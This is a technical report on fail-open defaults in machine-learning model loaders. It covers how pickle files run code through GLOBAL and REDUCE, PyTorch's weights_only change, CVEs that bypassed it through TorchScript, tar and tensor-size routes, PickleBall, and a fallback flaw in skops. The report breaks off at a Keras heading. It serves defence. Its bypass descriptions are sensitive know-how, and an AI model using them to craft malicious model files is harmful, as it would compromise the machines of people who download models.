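# Fail-open defaults in machine-learning software

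## What a fail-open default is and what loading a model involves

Machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras are software libraries for building, training and running models. Many users never train a model from scratch, and instead download one that someone else has published and use a framework function to load it into memory. A default is a setting or behaviour that applies unless someone changes it. A fail-open default allows an operation, such as loading a model, when nobody has established that it is safe, while a fail-closed default refuses it. In a framework, the default can determine whether a downloaded file supplies the model's numerical parameters or runs commands on the user's computer.

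When the power fails, a fail-open electric door lock releases and lets anyone in, while a fail-closed one stays shut, even to people with valid cards. The manufacturer decided in advance what the lock should do when it can't check a card, and most buyers don't learn which behavior it chose until there is an outage.

### The principle of fail-safe defaults

The rule for software appears in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", an idea the paper credits to E. Glaser in 1965. Nobody has access by default, and the designer specifies the conditions under which someone gets it. The alternative is to give everyone access by default and specify whom to keep out.

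Their argument assumes that the designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought. If the system refuses access by default, someone who needs one of those objects will be unable to reach it and will complain, so the designers find the mistake quickly. If the system allows access by default, anyone can reach the object, and normal use may never reveal the mistake.

The same reasoning applies to a program that loads model files. One loader might have a list of the object types it will rebuild, and another a list of the types it won't. If the maintainers leave a harmless type off the list of permitted ones, a user gets an error and reports it. If they leave a dangerous type off the list of forbidden ones, every model still loads, the tests pass, and the gap stays until someone looks for it.

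Confusingly, the door trade uses "fail-safe" for a lock that opens on failure, because people inside a burning building need to get out. This reversal points to a weakness in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 argument. Massacci, of the University of Trento, objects that the argument depends on the hypothesis that denied access is a safe state. For model loaders the hypothesis is mostly right, because a model that never loads can't harm the machine. It is less right for a hospital or a bank whose running service stops after an upgrade because the loader now rejects last year's file. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles "serve best as warnings" and that a violation is a symptom of potential trouble that designers should review. A permissive default is therefore not automatically a flaw, but its designers should explain why the potential trouble doesn't matter.

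Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, applied the principle to machine learning with examples from the behaviour of models. A system can withhold a prediction when the model's confidence is low, or discard a batch of training data that shifts performance too much. Loaders, by contrast, are ordinary software that runs before the model predicts anything.

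### Defaults, misconfigurations and bugs

Suppose a loader runs code from a file that its user thought contained only numbers. If the maintainers shipped the loader that way and the user changed nothing, the cause is an insecure default. If they shipped it with a protective setting on and the user turned it off, perhaps to get rid of an error message, the cause is a misconfiguration. If the setting was on but did not provide the protection described in the documentation, the cause is an implementation bug.

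The harm to the victim is the same in each case, but the fixes differ. Most users will never notice a bug patch, but a new default stops some files from loading. The categories also overlap. A function that accepts a safety option and then ignores it has a bug, because it doesn't do what its documentation says, and it also fails open, because the operation proceeds without the check.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, has no single entry for all of this. The closest in name is *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely", which has "Failing Open" as an alternate term. In the wording of October 2026, it covers a product whose design makes it fall back, after an error, to a state less secure than other available options. That fits a silent fallback, in which software switches to a less protected method without telling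 the user. MITRE says designers do this to "fail functional" and so keep administration and support costs down. But the definition requires an error or failure, so it doesn't cover a loader that runs whatever file it receives without error.

MITRE's *CWE-1188* covers some of the remaining cases, in which a product has an insecure default that its maker intends an installer, administrator or maintainer to change. MITRE explains that developers often choose defaults that make the product as open and easy to use as possible, assuming that the administrator can or should change them. Under this definition, the weakness is in the product, and a user who keeps the default has not misconfigured it.

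MITRE's *CWE-502*, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data", describes a weakness in how loaders handle untrusted files. Deserialisation means rebuilding program objects in memory from a stored file or message, and the weakness is doing so without sufficiently ensuring that the result will be valid. The entry lists "pickling" as an alternate term, after pickle, Python's built-in serialisation format, whose files are instructions that the loader carries out. MITRE marks the weakness as "Often Prevalent" in AI and machine-learning technology.

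OWASP is a foundation best known for its list of the ten most critical risks in web applications. The 2025 edition covers failing open under a new category in tenth place, Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions, SecurityWeek reported. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*, which follows OWASP's release candidate of November 2025, includes CWE-636. CWE-502 belongs to a different category, Software or Data Integrity Failures, and MITRE's entry for CWE-1188 shows no 2025 OWASP category. Anyone who searches vulnerability records for fail-open defaults under one label will therefore miss some. As of January 2008, MITRE knew of few examples of CWE-636 with a CVE, the public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability, because design problems are hard to fix and people rarely report them.

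### One loading call, step by step

A model hub is a site where anyone can publish models for others to download. The Hugging Face Hub, one of the most popular, has over 2.1 million models, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). Each model has a repository, a folder of files with a version history. Most of the repository's size comes from the weights, the numbers that training produced, which can take up many gigabytes. A configuration file, usually in the text format JSON, lists the type of model, the number of layers and their sizes. A language model also needs files for its tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model works on. Some repositories also contain Python code, typically because the library doesn't include the model's design yet.

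To load a model, the user writes one line of code that names the repository. The library then contacts the hub, downloads the files it needs and keeps copies on disk. It reads the name of the model's architecture from the configuration file and looks in its own code for a matching class, a template for building objects. If the class exists only in the repository's Python files, the library has to import them, and importing Python code means running it. Hugging Face's trust_remote_code setting lets the user permit or forbid that step. The library then uses the class to build the network layer by layer, with the sizes given in the configuration. Finally, it opens the weights file, rebuilds the arrays of numbers and copies each into its layer.

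Other ecosystems package the same components differently. Keras puts them in a .keras archive, a ZIP file built around a config.json file. TensorFlow's SavedModel is a directory that holds a computation graph (the network written out as a chain of operations), the weights and optional extra files. PyTorch Hub points to GitHub repositories instead of hosting models itself. Each repository has an entry script called hubconf.py. To load a model, PyTorch Hub's load function must download the repository and run the model-loading code in it.

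At each stage, the library acts on something a stranger wrote. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) write in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that "model artifacts are not passive inputs". How much a stranger can do at each stage depends heavily on the file format.

### File formats

Digregorio and colleagues classify formats by how they represent a model and how much of it they store. Code-based formats, most notably pickle, store program objects directly. Data-based formats describe the model in a declarative notation such as JSON, and the framework builds the objects from that description. A self-contained format holds everything needed to restore the model with one call, while a weights-only format holds only the numbers, so the user must supply the model's definition separately. The table follows their classification of formats from five widely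 used frameworks, including scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning, and XGBoost, which builds ensembles of decision trees.

| Format and setting | Representation | Contents | Can the file run code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras .keras, safe mode on | Data-based (JSON) | Whole model | Safe mode is meant to block embedded Python code |
| Keras .keras, safe mode off | JSON, may embed Python code | Whole model | Yes, by design |
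| TensorFlow SavedModel | Data-based (graph) | Whole model | Yes, by design |
| TensorFlow checkpoint | Data-based (raw numbers) | Weights only | No, but the model's code comes from elsewhere |
| PyTorch, weights_only=False | Code-based (pickle) | Whole model | Yes, by design |
| PyTorch, weights_only=True | Code-based (pickle) | Weights only | A restricted loader limits what it rebuilds |
| scikit-learn with pickle | Code-based | Whole model | Yes, by design |
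| scikit-learn exported to ONNX | Data-based (graph) | Whole model, for predictions | Unlikely: a limited set of operators |
| XGBoost model file | Data-based (JSON) | Whole model, without some training settings | The file holds no executable code |

The SavedModel format in the table doesn't use pickle and is data-based, yet TensorFlow's developers describe it as insecure for untrusted models. A data-based file can contain the name of a function, and if the loader looks up that name and calls whatever it finds, the file determines which function runs. This report therefore uses a stricter term, data-only, for formats that hold numbers and plain values and give the loader no code to run or look up. Hugging Face's safetensors format, which stores arrays with their names, shapes and number types, is data-only. A JSON file from which a loader picks Python classes to import is data-based but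 not data-only.

PyTorch's weights_only=True setting still reads pickle, but through a restricted loader that rebuilds only objects on an approved list, in this case arrays of numbers and primitive types. The user then has to get the model's code separately, and if it comes from the same stranger as the weights, the user is little safer. Digregorio and colleagues count this among the open problems in their 2026 paper, because architectures, custom layers, preprocessing and dependencies still have to be distributed somehow, which shifts trust to whatever is used to distribute them. XGBoost mostly avoids the problem because its models all have the same fixed structure and the library already contains the code. Even so, its documentation recommends pickle to users who also need to pass on the training settings.

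### The attacker

In Digregorio and colleagues' threat model, the attacker wants arbitrary code execution, the ability to run commands of their choice with the victim's privileges. They can create, modify and distribute model files, either by uploading them to a hub as seemingly legitimate resources or by sending them privately through email or cloud storage. They have no prior access to the victim's machine and can't change its environment or the options the victim passes to the loader.

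That last restriction makes defaults important. A victim who passes no options gets the settings the maintainers chose, which the attacker can read in the public source code before writing the attack.

The threat model consists mostly of model files, along with the configuration and any code in the same repository. A 2026 paper extends it to files that do harm only later, when the model makes predictions or trains further. For software that accepts objects from other machines, a complete threat model also has to include network messages. MITRE gives the example of a server that unpickles a login token from an incoming message before checking the token's signature. By the time it checks, the server has already carried out the instructions in the pickle. The remedy is to authenticate the raw bytes first or, better, to use a format without instructions. Attacks that only make a model predict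 wrongly are a separate subject.

Attackers of this kind exist, but it is harder to say how many. Digregorio and colleagues cite monitoring of Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models in three months. They also cite the security company Protect AI, which by April 2025 had flagged 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. The smaller figure is the better guide to actual malice, because a suspicious construct may not be an attack.

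### Four assumptions behind permissive defaults

A permissive loader does no harm to a researcher who trains a model and reloads it the next morning on the same machine. Four assumptions hold in that case, and each justifies a particular kind of default.

Some fail-open defaults rest on the belief that a model file is only data. These include loaders that open any format, even pickle, without user confirmation, and libraries that treat a configuration file as harmless settings while importing the code it names. The same belief makes a silent fallback to an older format seem like a convenience for people with old files. It also underlies malware scanners that pass files they could not read.

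Running a repository's Python code by default, or letting the library override a user's refusal to run it, makes sense only if the author is trustworthy. That trust must also cover everyone who can write to the repository, the security of their passwords, and later versions of the code, since a download by name normally fetches the newest version.

Some servers rely on the network being private. They accept messages from any machine that can reach them, without asking for a password, and rebuild the objects the messages contain. This may be tolerable on a closed cluster, but not once someone opens the port to the internet or an attacker gains access to one machine in the cluster.

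The last assumption behind the default is that the machine holds nothing of value, so the loader can run with all the user's privileges and no isolation. Kaggle, a data-science platform with its own model collection, relies on something like this when it runs models in isolated cloud notebooks. The same file gets no such isolation on a laptop, and laptops used to try out models often store access tokens for the hub. An attacker who steals a token with write permission can publish files under the victim's name, and people who download them will believe they come from an author they know.

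## How a pickle file runs code, and how restricted loading limits it

Of the model file formats, pickle is the furthest from plain data. A pickle file is a program for a small interpreter inside Python, the pickle virtual machine, which carries out the file's instructions in order and then returns the object it has built. The instructions include no branches or loops. Applegate and Kellas (2026) warn in *PICKLEFUZZER* that this makes pickle look simpler than it is, since its instructions can change several separate areas of the machine's memory.

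### The pickle virtual machine

The pickle machine works mainly with a stack, a pile of values where instructions add and remove items at the top. About half of all pickle instructions just push a new value. The machine also has a metastack, which holds part of the stack aside while the machine collects a group of items, and a memo, a numbered store for objects that the file uses more than once. These are enough to rebuild numbers, text, lists and dictionaries.

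Model libraries also save objects of their own design, and the library must define how pickle restores them. To save such an object, pickle calls its `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and the arguments to give it. Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments into the file. When someone loads the file, pickle finds the function by name, calls it with those arguments and uses the result as the restored object. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a class for tensors (arrays of numbers) whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from disk, along with the name of the file to read.

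A pickle file runs code mainly through two instructions, GLOBAL and REDUCE. GLOBAL looks up a function by name, importing the Python module that contains it, and pushes the function onto the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and pushes the result. Neither instruction checks whether the function is related to models. The harmless program below calls print, the Python function that writes text on the screen.

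| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL builtins print | Looks up print and pushes it | print |
| BINUNICODE hello | Pushes a piece of text | print, "hello" |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text as a set of one argument | print, ("hello",) |
| REDUCE | Takes off both items, calls print and pushes the result | None |
| STOP | Ends the program and returns the top item | (empty) |

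The fourth instruction prints "hello" on the screen. No model exists at that point, and this file never produces one, because its result is None, Python's value for "nothing". Any check on the loaded object would come too late. The file could also have discarded the None and rebuilt an ordinary model, leaving the user with no reason to suspect that anything else had run.

Python's standard library includes functions that run operating-system commands, and GLOBAL can look them up just as it looks up print. The file only has to name such a function, which is already on the victim's machine, so the attacker doesn't need to include any Python code. A delayed version of the attack uses BUILD, an instruction that sets an object's attributes. Kellas and colleagues include in their threat model a file that replaces one of the model's methods, so that the attacker's code runs after loading, when the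 user uses the model. They date public warnings about pickle to 2011, and Python's developers advise users never to unpickle untrusted data.

Anyone who wants to restrict this machine has no official specification to work from. Python ships three implementations that serve as the standard: one written in Python, a faster one in C that normally does the loading, and a disassembler that lists a file's instructions without running them. Applegate and Kellas built a tool to find where the three behave differently. They worked out a grammar from the source code, generated random valid programs (of up to 20 instructions by default), ran each program through the implementations, and compared the errors and the final contents of the machine's memory. They found 14 discrepancies. Four could let a malicious file past security scanners, which often rely on the disassembler. By the time they wrote, the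 Python Software Foundation had released six fixes.

Writing a restricted unpickler by hand is error-prone too. Applegate and Kellas cite a study in which Huang and colleagues examined projects with their own restricted unpicklers and found that 25% had insecure ones.

### How common pickle still is

Frameworks chose pickle largely because it comes with Python, the main language for using models, and can save almost any object with one function call, including a newly written model class. A purpose-built format would have required someone to decide in advance what a model could contain. Kellas and colleagues say pickle remains in use because people know it, PyTorch is still the main framework for developing models, and converting models to other formats causes compatibility problems.

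Applegate and Kellas report that downloads of pickle model repositories on Hugging Face rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion a month in the two years to March 2025. The figure comes from the PickleBall paper, which Andreas Kellas also co-wrote. Kellas and colleagues counted repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month at ten points in time and identified formats by file extension. They used two existing datasets for 2023 and collected their own data from Hugging Face from August 2024. The number of repositories counted grew from 2,296 to 16,661, so much of the rise in downloads may reflect the growth of the hub, and some of it perhaps the change of data source.

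The 2.1 billion also counts all downloads of repositories that contain at least one pickle file, even if the user doesn't download the pickle. About 1.7 billion of them went to repositories that offer the same model in safetensors, the data-only format, so those users may never open the pickle. Repositories with only pickle models still had a little over 400 million downloads a month, which is the better measure of how many downloads leave the user no choice.

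At the last measurement, 44.9% of the repositories contained a pickle model, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models existed only as pickle. More than 500 of the pickle-only models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. These figures are more than a year and a half old. Large language models have moved further away from pickle than most other models. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 released them in safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found versions fine-tuned by other people, who had added a small pickle file that recorded the training settings.

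### PyTorch changes its default

Since version 1.6, PyTorch's torch.save function has written a ZIP archive by default, according to the framework's documentation, *Serialization semantics*. Most of the archive is a folder of raw numbers. The archive also contains a small file named data.pkl, a pickle program that describes how the numbers fit together. PyTorch's loading function, torch.load, has to run data.pkl to load the weights, and it originally did so without restriction.

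PyTorch 1.13, released in late 2022, added an option to torch.load called weights_only. The change that introduced it, PyTorch's *Add weights_only option to torch.load*, describes the option as limiting the file to basic Python values such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, plus tensors and a few related PyTorch types. The option was off by default, so users got the unrestricted loader unless they knew of the problem and either remembered to turn the option on at every call or set an environment variable that forced it on everywhere.

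From version 2.4, PyTorch warned users that the default would change. *torch.load is being flipped to use weights_only=True*, a November 2024 post by the developer mikaylagawarecki, announced that the change had reached the daily test builds. The post called the old behaviour "inherently unsafe" and cited a recent case at ByteDance in which, by its account, an intern had attacked training on a large cluster, partly by hiding code in checkpoints, the saved copies of a model that training produces. Colleagues had more reason to trust an insider's files than a stranger's upload to a hub, so the danger was different.

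PyTorch 2.6, released on January 29, 2025, made weights_only=True the default, more than two years after the option first appeared. PyTorch's release post described the change as an important security improvement that breaks backward compatibility.

With weights_only on, torch.load uses PyTorch's own version of the pickle machine. At a GLOBAL instruction, the loader looks up the name in an approved list instead of importing it. If the name isn't there, the loader stops with an error, so the print program from the table fails at its first instruction. REDUCE can call only approved functions, and BUILD works only on tensors, parameters, ordered dictionaries and types the user has approved. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on a scanner for pickle-based models, reproduces much of the current list. None of the entries it shows opens files or starts programs. They include Python's sets, counters and ordered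 dictionaries, as well as PyTorch's tensor and several dozen number types, down to one-bit integers.

### What broke, and the ways back

Files that contain only a model's "state dict", a dictionary that maps each parameter's name to its array of numbers, still load. PyTorch has long advised saving models this way and letting the program that loads the file supply the model's code. Files containing a whole model object now fail to load, and mikaylagawarecki told users to set weights_only=False for them. Customised tensors, and arrays from NumPy (the standard Python library for numerical work), also fail to load until the user approves the functions and classes they need.

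Kellas and colleagues traced which functions and classes each model file uses, without running the files, in the 1,500 most popular of 4,553 pickle-only repositories. In 219 of the 1,426 repositories they could analyse, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function or class that was not on PyTorch's approved list. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Together they needed only 36 unlisted functions and classes, many from major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers. This suggests that much of the incompatibility comes from a few common habits and little from unusual models.

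A user whose file fails to load has several ways to load it anyway. The simplest is to pass weights_only=False, which restores the unrestricted loader for that call. Passing a custom pickle module also bypasses the new default. A narrower option is to approve individual functions and classes, either for the whole program or for one block of code. PyTorch provides a tool that lists the functions and classes a file needs, but it can miss types that the program builds while loading, such as NumPy's number types.

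People who can't edit the code that calls torch.load can also set one of two environment variables. One forces the restricted loader on everywhere, even where the code specifies the unrestricted one. The other turns the restriction off only in calls that don't set the option themselves, so it is rightly the weaker of the two.

The error message is less well arranged. The first option it lists is re-running with weights_only=False, which "will likely succeed", with a warning that the file could then run arbitrary code. The second is approving individual functions. Someone with a deadline and a file from a well-known author will probably take the first. The distinction between defaults and misconfigurations then shifts responsibility from PyTorch's maintainers to the user.

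Often, though, the developers of another library have already decided for the user whether to restrict loading. The maintainers of flair, a text-processing library, explicitly turned the restricted loader off because flair's models contain objects that PyTorch doesn't approve. One flair model had over a million downloads when Kellas and colleagues examined it. To satisfy themselves that it was harmless, they had to go through its operations and then the library's source code, which few users would do for every model.

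Other projects moved toward restricted loading, some slowly. In *Use weights_only=True for remaining torch.load() calls*, adrianlizarraga (2026), a contributor to ONNX Runtime, a widely used engine for running trained models, was still converting the project's own calls in May 2026, well over a year after PyTorch 2.6. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026), an advisory published in July 2026, describes a flaw that let a malicious checkpoint run code in a popular collection of image models until version 1.0.26 fixed it. The advisory doesn't identify the setting at fault, but it is evidence that PyTorch's new default did not by itself make the libraries built on PyTorch safe.

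### CVE-2025-32434

On April 18, 2025, users learned that torch.load could run code from a file even with the protective setting, weights_only=True, turned on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes the flaw, which affects PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier and has a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Version 2.6.0, released almost three months before the disclosure, already contained the fix. PyTorch's own advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), credits the discovery to Ji'an Zhou, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, and notes that the official documentation had called the setting safe. The flaw therefore affected careful users who had turned the setting on because they knew pickle files could run code.

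Accounts of the cause differ. In *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, a talk at the DEF CON security conference, Zhou and Song (2025) traced the problem to TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model together with its program, which PyTorch's own engine runs. They found that torch.load accepted TorchScript files even with weights_only=True, and they used several vulnerabilities in the engine to execute code. On this account, the approved list itself did not fail, because the file went to a different loader that the list did not cover.

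Alexander Lent gave the other explanation in a comment on Hanwate's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025), the bug report for the Linux distribution Fedora. PyTorch could still read an old format based on tar archives, but only in the unsafe way. Lent wrote that it loaded such files unsafely even with weights_only=True. A patch for version 2.5.1 in Fedora's files makes torch.load stop with an error instead. It also changes a PyTorch test that had expected an old tar file to load successfully with the setting on. That test fits Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that mistakes that grant access can go unnoticed.

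Both gaps seem to have existed, and PyTorch also changed torch.load so that it doesn't pass files to the TorchScript loader when weights_only is on. But the finders' account of what CVE-2025-32434 refers to should carry more weight. If they are right, Fedora's patch, which deals only with tar files, would leave the route they found open on an older version. Upgrading to 2.6 or later works whichever account is right.

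Not everyone can upgrade. In a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user who had to stay on that version was getting errors after trying to copy ten changes into it from 2.6. Someone replied that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models, which nobody should generally do. That is true, but the setting is mainly useful for files the user has reason to doubt, so following this advice leaves it with little purpose.

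Ultralytics' *Community Notice*, from the company behind the YOLO image-recognition models, advised users to upgrade to PyTorch 2.6 and to load weights only from official, trusted sources. The advice about sources is important for the company's own customers because many YOLO files need objects that are not on PyTorch's approved list. Bandit's *B614*, a rule in a tool that checks Python code for security mistakes, flags unrestricted uses of torch.load and recommends weights_only=True as a safe alternative. On PyTorch 2.5.1, a developer who followed that recommendation would have removed the warning but left the code vulnerable.

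### Later flaws in the same loader

In October 2025 PyTorch's developers added the limits of weights_only to their documentation and security policy. According to the current documentation, the setting does not protect against denial of service, in which a file crashes the program or exhausts the machine's resources. The developers also cannot rule out memory corruption, in which a program writes outside the space reserved for its data. An attacker who controls such a write can sometimes use it to run code. Even a file that loads successfully may produce an object that corrupts memory later, such as a table of positions that point outside the array they refer to.

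A case of this kind followed in January 2026. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes a vulnerability, CVE-2026-24747, in how the restricted loader handled pickle instructions and the blocks of numbers in the archive. Version 2.10.0 fixed it. The advisory text in GCVE's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) again credits Zhou and lists two defects. The instructions that add entries to a dictionary also worked on objects that weren't dictionaries, and the loader did not check the declared number of elements against the amount of data in the file. A malicious file could exploit either defect without naming a forbidden function, so a shorter approved list would not have helped.

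*New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) appears to describe the second of these defects. Cherny, who works for the security vendor Cato Networks, reported to PyTorch in December 2025 that a file could declare a large tensor but supply very little data for it. The loader then reserved a small space and returned a tensor that allowed reads and writes far beyond it. PyTorch's security team closed the report as out of scope on January 29, 2026, two days after the advisory on CVE-2026-24747 came out. Cherny cites no CVE number for the PyTorch flaw, so the match is likely but unconfirmed.

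A 2026 talk at the Black Hat Asia conference also involved TorchScript. According to Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?*, the speakers used TorchScript files to reach a memory flaw despite weights_only=True and demonstrated the full attack on a running installation of the search engine OpenSearch. The newsletter gives no version numbers, so it is unclear whether the attack works on current releases.

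Restricted loading with weights_only=True still protects users on an up-to-date version of PyTorch from the easy attack. An attacker can exploit the ordinary unpickler by naming one function, but exploiting the restricted loader requires finding a flaw in PyTorch's own code, which the maintainers can then fix.

### PickleBall: a separate list for each library

PyTorch uses the same approved list for everyone, so flair's models fail to load. Extending the list to cover flair would make it longer than most users need. Kellas and colleagues instead propose PickleBall, a replacement for Python's pickle module that uses a separate policy for each library. They reason that a harmless file needs only the functions and classes that rebuild a particular kind of model, and that anyone can work these out from the library's published source code. This doesn't require the program that trained and saved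 the model, which authors seldom publish.

PickleBall starts from the class of the model the user expects to load and keeps a queue of classes to examine. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall approves the function that the method returns for both lookup and calling, and adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue. Otherwise, it approves the class for lookup and adds its subclasses and the types of all its attributes to the queue. Each class enters the queue only once. When the queue is empty, the policy is complete and consists of two lists, one of names that a file may look up and a shorter one of functions that it may call.

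The separation matters because the first list gets long. For flair it has 1,186 entries, while the flair models in the test referred to only 34 names, some of them not on the list. The second list has 62 entries, while the models contained calls to only 6 functions, some of them also not on the list. The machine can create objects from classes on the first list, but a file can call only the functions on the second. PickleBall also stops a file from renaming an item on the first list so that it is treated as an item on the second.

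This sort of analysis is unreliable in Python because a program can attach new attributes to an object at any time, and the source code doesn't always reveal their types. Some policies will therefore leave out things that harmless models need. When PickleBall reaches an unapproved name, it puts an inert stand-in in place of the object, continues loading, and raises an error only if something later tries to use the stand-in. This helps because many models contain leftovers from training, such as the paths of output files, that are never used again.

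Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. The harmless models came from Hugging Face and belonged to 16 libraries. Earlier researchers had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the team built the other two to evade scanners. A harmless model passed if it loaded, completed a task, and gave the same output as it did under ordinary pickle. PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the harmless ones, or 79.8%. PyTorch's restricted loader, with its default list, also blocked every malicious model, but it loaded only 157 harmless ones, or 62.3%.

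| Library | Harmless models | Loaded by PyTorch's restricted loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| All 16 libraries | 252 | 157 | 201 |

The totals depend heavily on which libraries are in the sample. The two loaders do equally well on eleven of the sixteen, and all of PickleBall's advantage comes from four libraries whose models PyTorch's list always rejects. PickleBall does worse on MeloTTS, where two models load a second pickle file while running. It blocked that file because it replaces the pickle module for the whole program. The test of PyTorch's loader covered only loading the model, so it did not include the second file.

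PickleBall rejected 51 harmless models, but these failures look easier to fix than one might expect from that number. Of the 51, 44 were YOLO models that refer to the same code by two names, one with the library's name in front and one without. In four other cases, a leftover from training affected loading. One PyAnnote model relied on a class that the library now keeps only as an empty placeholder for old files.

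The comparison also included two scanners. They rejected fewer harmless models, but missed 9 and 40 of the 84 malicious ones.

Working out a policy took 9 to 30 seconds on a laptop and has to be repeated only when the library changes. Enforcing the policy added a median of 1.75% to loading time compared with the slower Python version of pickle, so the slowdown relative to the C version that people normally use would be higher. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source of five of the libraries by hand, changing about 10 to 100 lines in each, because their analysis software could not read some newer Python features. For PyTorch's own modules, which contain a lot of C code, they supplemented the analysis with PyTorch's existing approved list.

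PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files, a good result against the attacks of the time. Each file called a function that no model needs, such as one that runs a system command, and any sensible approved list excludes such functions. None of the files was designed to evade PickleBall.

### Misuse of approved functions

An approved list controls which functions a pickle file may call, but not their arguments or the order of the calls. In Kellas and colleagues' example, a function reads weights from a named file. The approved list for that library would have to include this function, because the library's models can't load without it. But the pickle supplies the file name, so whoever wrote the pickle can name a different file, and the loader will still allow the call. Whether that causes harm depends on how the function handles an unexpected file.

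Kellas and colleagues compare this with "return-to-libc" attacks on compiled programs, in which an attacker who cannot add new code calls functions that the program already contains. They knew of no such attack on PickleBall or PyTorch's restricted loader, but they leave open whether one is possible. The attack strategies that Huang and colleagues devised against restricted unpicklers work best where a file can reach the objects inside an approved object. Both loaders forbid that, so an attacker has to search the approved list by hand for something useful. Liu and colleagues have automated the search for useful functions, but their tool looks for ones that scanners have failed to forbid, and nobody had yet used it on a loader's approved list.

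The risk grows as more functions are added to the list of those allowed. PyTorch's default entries mostly describe numbers and arrays, which offer little to misuse. PickleBall's policies allow around 60 functions for each library, and the people who wrote those functions probably had no reason to expect malicious arguments. Users also add entries, usually because an error message suggested it, and PyTorch's documentation notes that a function on the list can then run during loading. To decide whether such a function is safe, users have to work out what it would do with any input, which is harder than judging whether its author is honest. Users of skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, have to make a similar judgement about which types to approve. Safetensors files contain no function names, so their users don't have to make this judgement.

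## Silent fallbacks from a safe loader to an unsafe one

An approved list protects users only if the file reaches the loader that enforces it. In both accounts of CVE-2025-32434, torch.load passed some files to an older loader without such a list, even though the user had set weights_only=True. Other libraries have contained similar fallbacks, often just a few lines long, that let people keep loading old files.

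```text
load(file):
    if the file is in the new format:
        try:
            return protected_load(file)
        if that fails:
            carry on
    return old_load(file)
```

Real code usually has only one of the two routes to the last line, either the format check or the retry after an error. Both are helpful when the file isn't malicious. If a colleague saved a model years ago in a format that only the old loader can read, the user still gets the model without learning about formats.

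Each condition in the algorithm depends on the file's name, its first few bytes, or whether it contains something the protected loader rejects, so an attacker who writes the file chooses the branch. They can reach the old loader by producing a file that the protected loader won't accept, without finding a flaw in it. A retry makes this especially easy, because the protected loader is supposed to reject dangerous files, and the retry sends every rejected file to the old loader. The combination is then about as safe as the old loader alone. Ordinary tests won't reveal the problem, since old and new files all load as expected.

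Network protocols have been vulnerable to a similar problem, called a downgrade attack. Web browsers used to retry a failed secure connection with an older version of the encryption protocol, because some servers couldn't handle the newer one. An attacker could make the first attempts fail and then exploit weaknesses in the old version, as the POODLE attack of 2014 did with SSL 3.0, a protocol from 1996. Engineers switched off SSL 3.0 and had browsers mark their retries so that an up-to-date server could reject an unnecessary one. Marking retries relies on an honest server, but when a loader opens a malicious model file, the only other party is the attacker, who chose the file's format.

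### Skops: any file that is not a ZIP archive

Skops stores a scikit-learn model in a .skops file, a ZIP archive containing a JSON description of the model. It loads only types that are trusted by default or that the user has approved. Skops can also generate model cards, which explain what a model is and how to use it. To make one, the user creates a Card object and gives it the path of a model file, which Skops loads through the get_model function.

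GitHub's *SKOPS Card.get_model happily allows arbitrary code execution* (2025) reproduces the faulty code, which checked whether the file was a ZIP archive. If it was, skops's own loader opened it and applied the user's list of trusted types. If it wasn't, the code called joblib.load without warning. Joblib, which many people use to save scikit-learn models, relies on pickle, so loading the file could run arbitrary code.

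The library's history suggests why the second branch existed. skops' *Changelog* lists model cards in the first release but the secure format only from version 0.3, which also let users give a card the path to a model file. At that point most people's scikit-learn models would have been in joblib or pickle files, so a card generator that rejected them would have been of little use.

The code wrongly treated any file in another format as a legitimate older model. The list of trusted types had no effect on such a file, because the code never passed it to joblib. The code identified the format only from the file's contents, so a pickle file named model.skops also went to joblib, even though its user had every reason to think that skops was checking it.

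Digregorio and colleagues reported the flaw, CVE-2025-54886, and proposed the fix that the maintainers adopted in version 0.13.0. Card now has an allow_pickle option, which is off by default. According to the security company Miggo, a file in another format causes an error unless the user turns the option on.

### Keras: an option that never reached the loader

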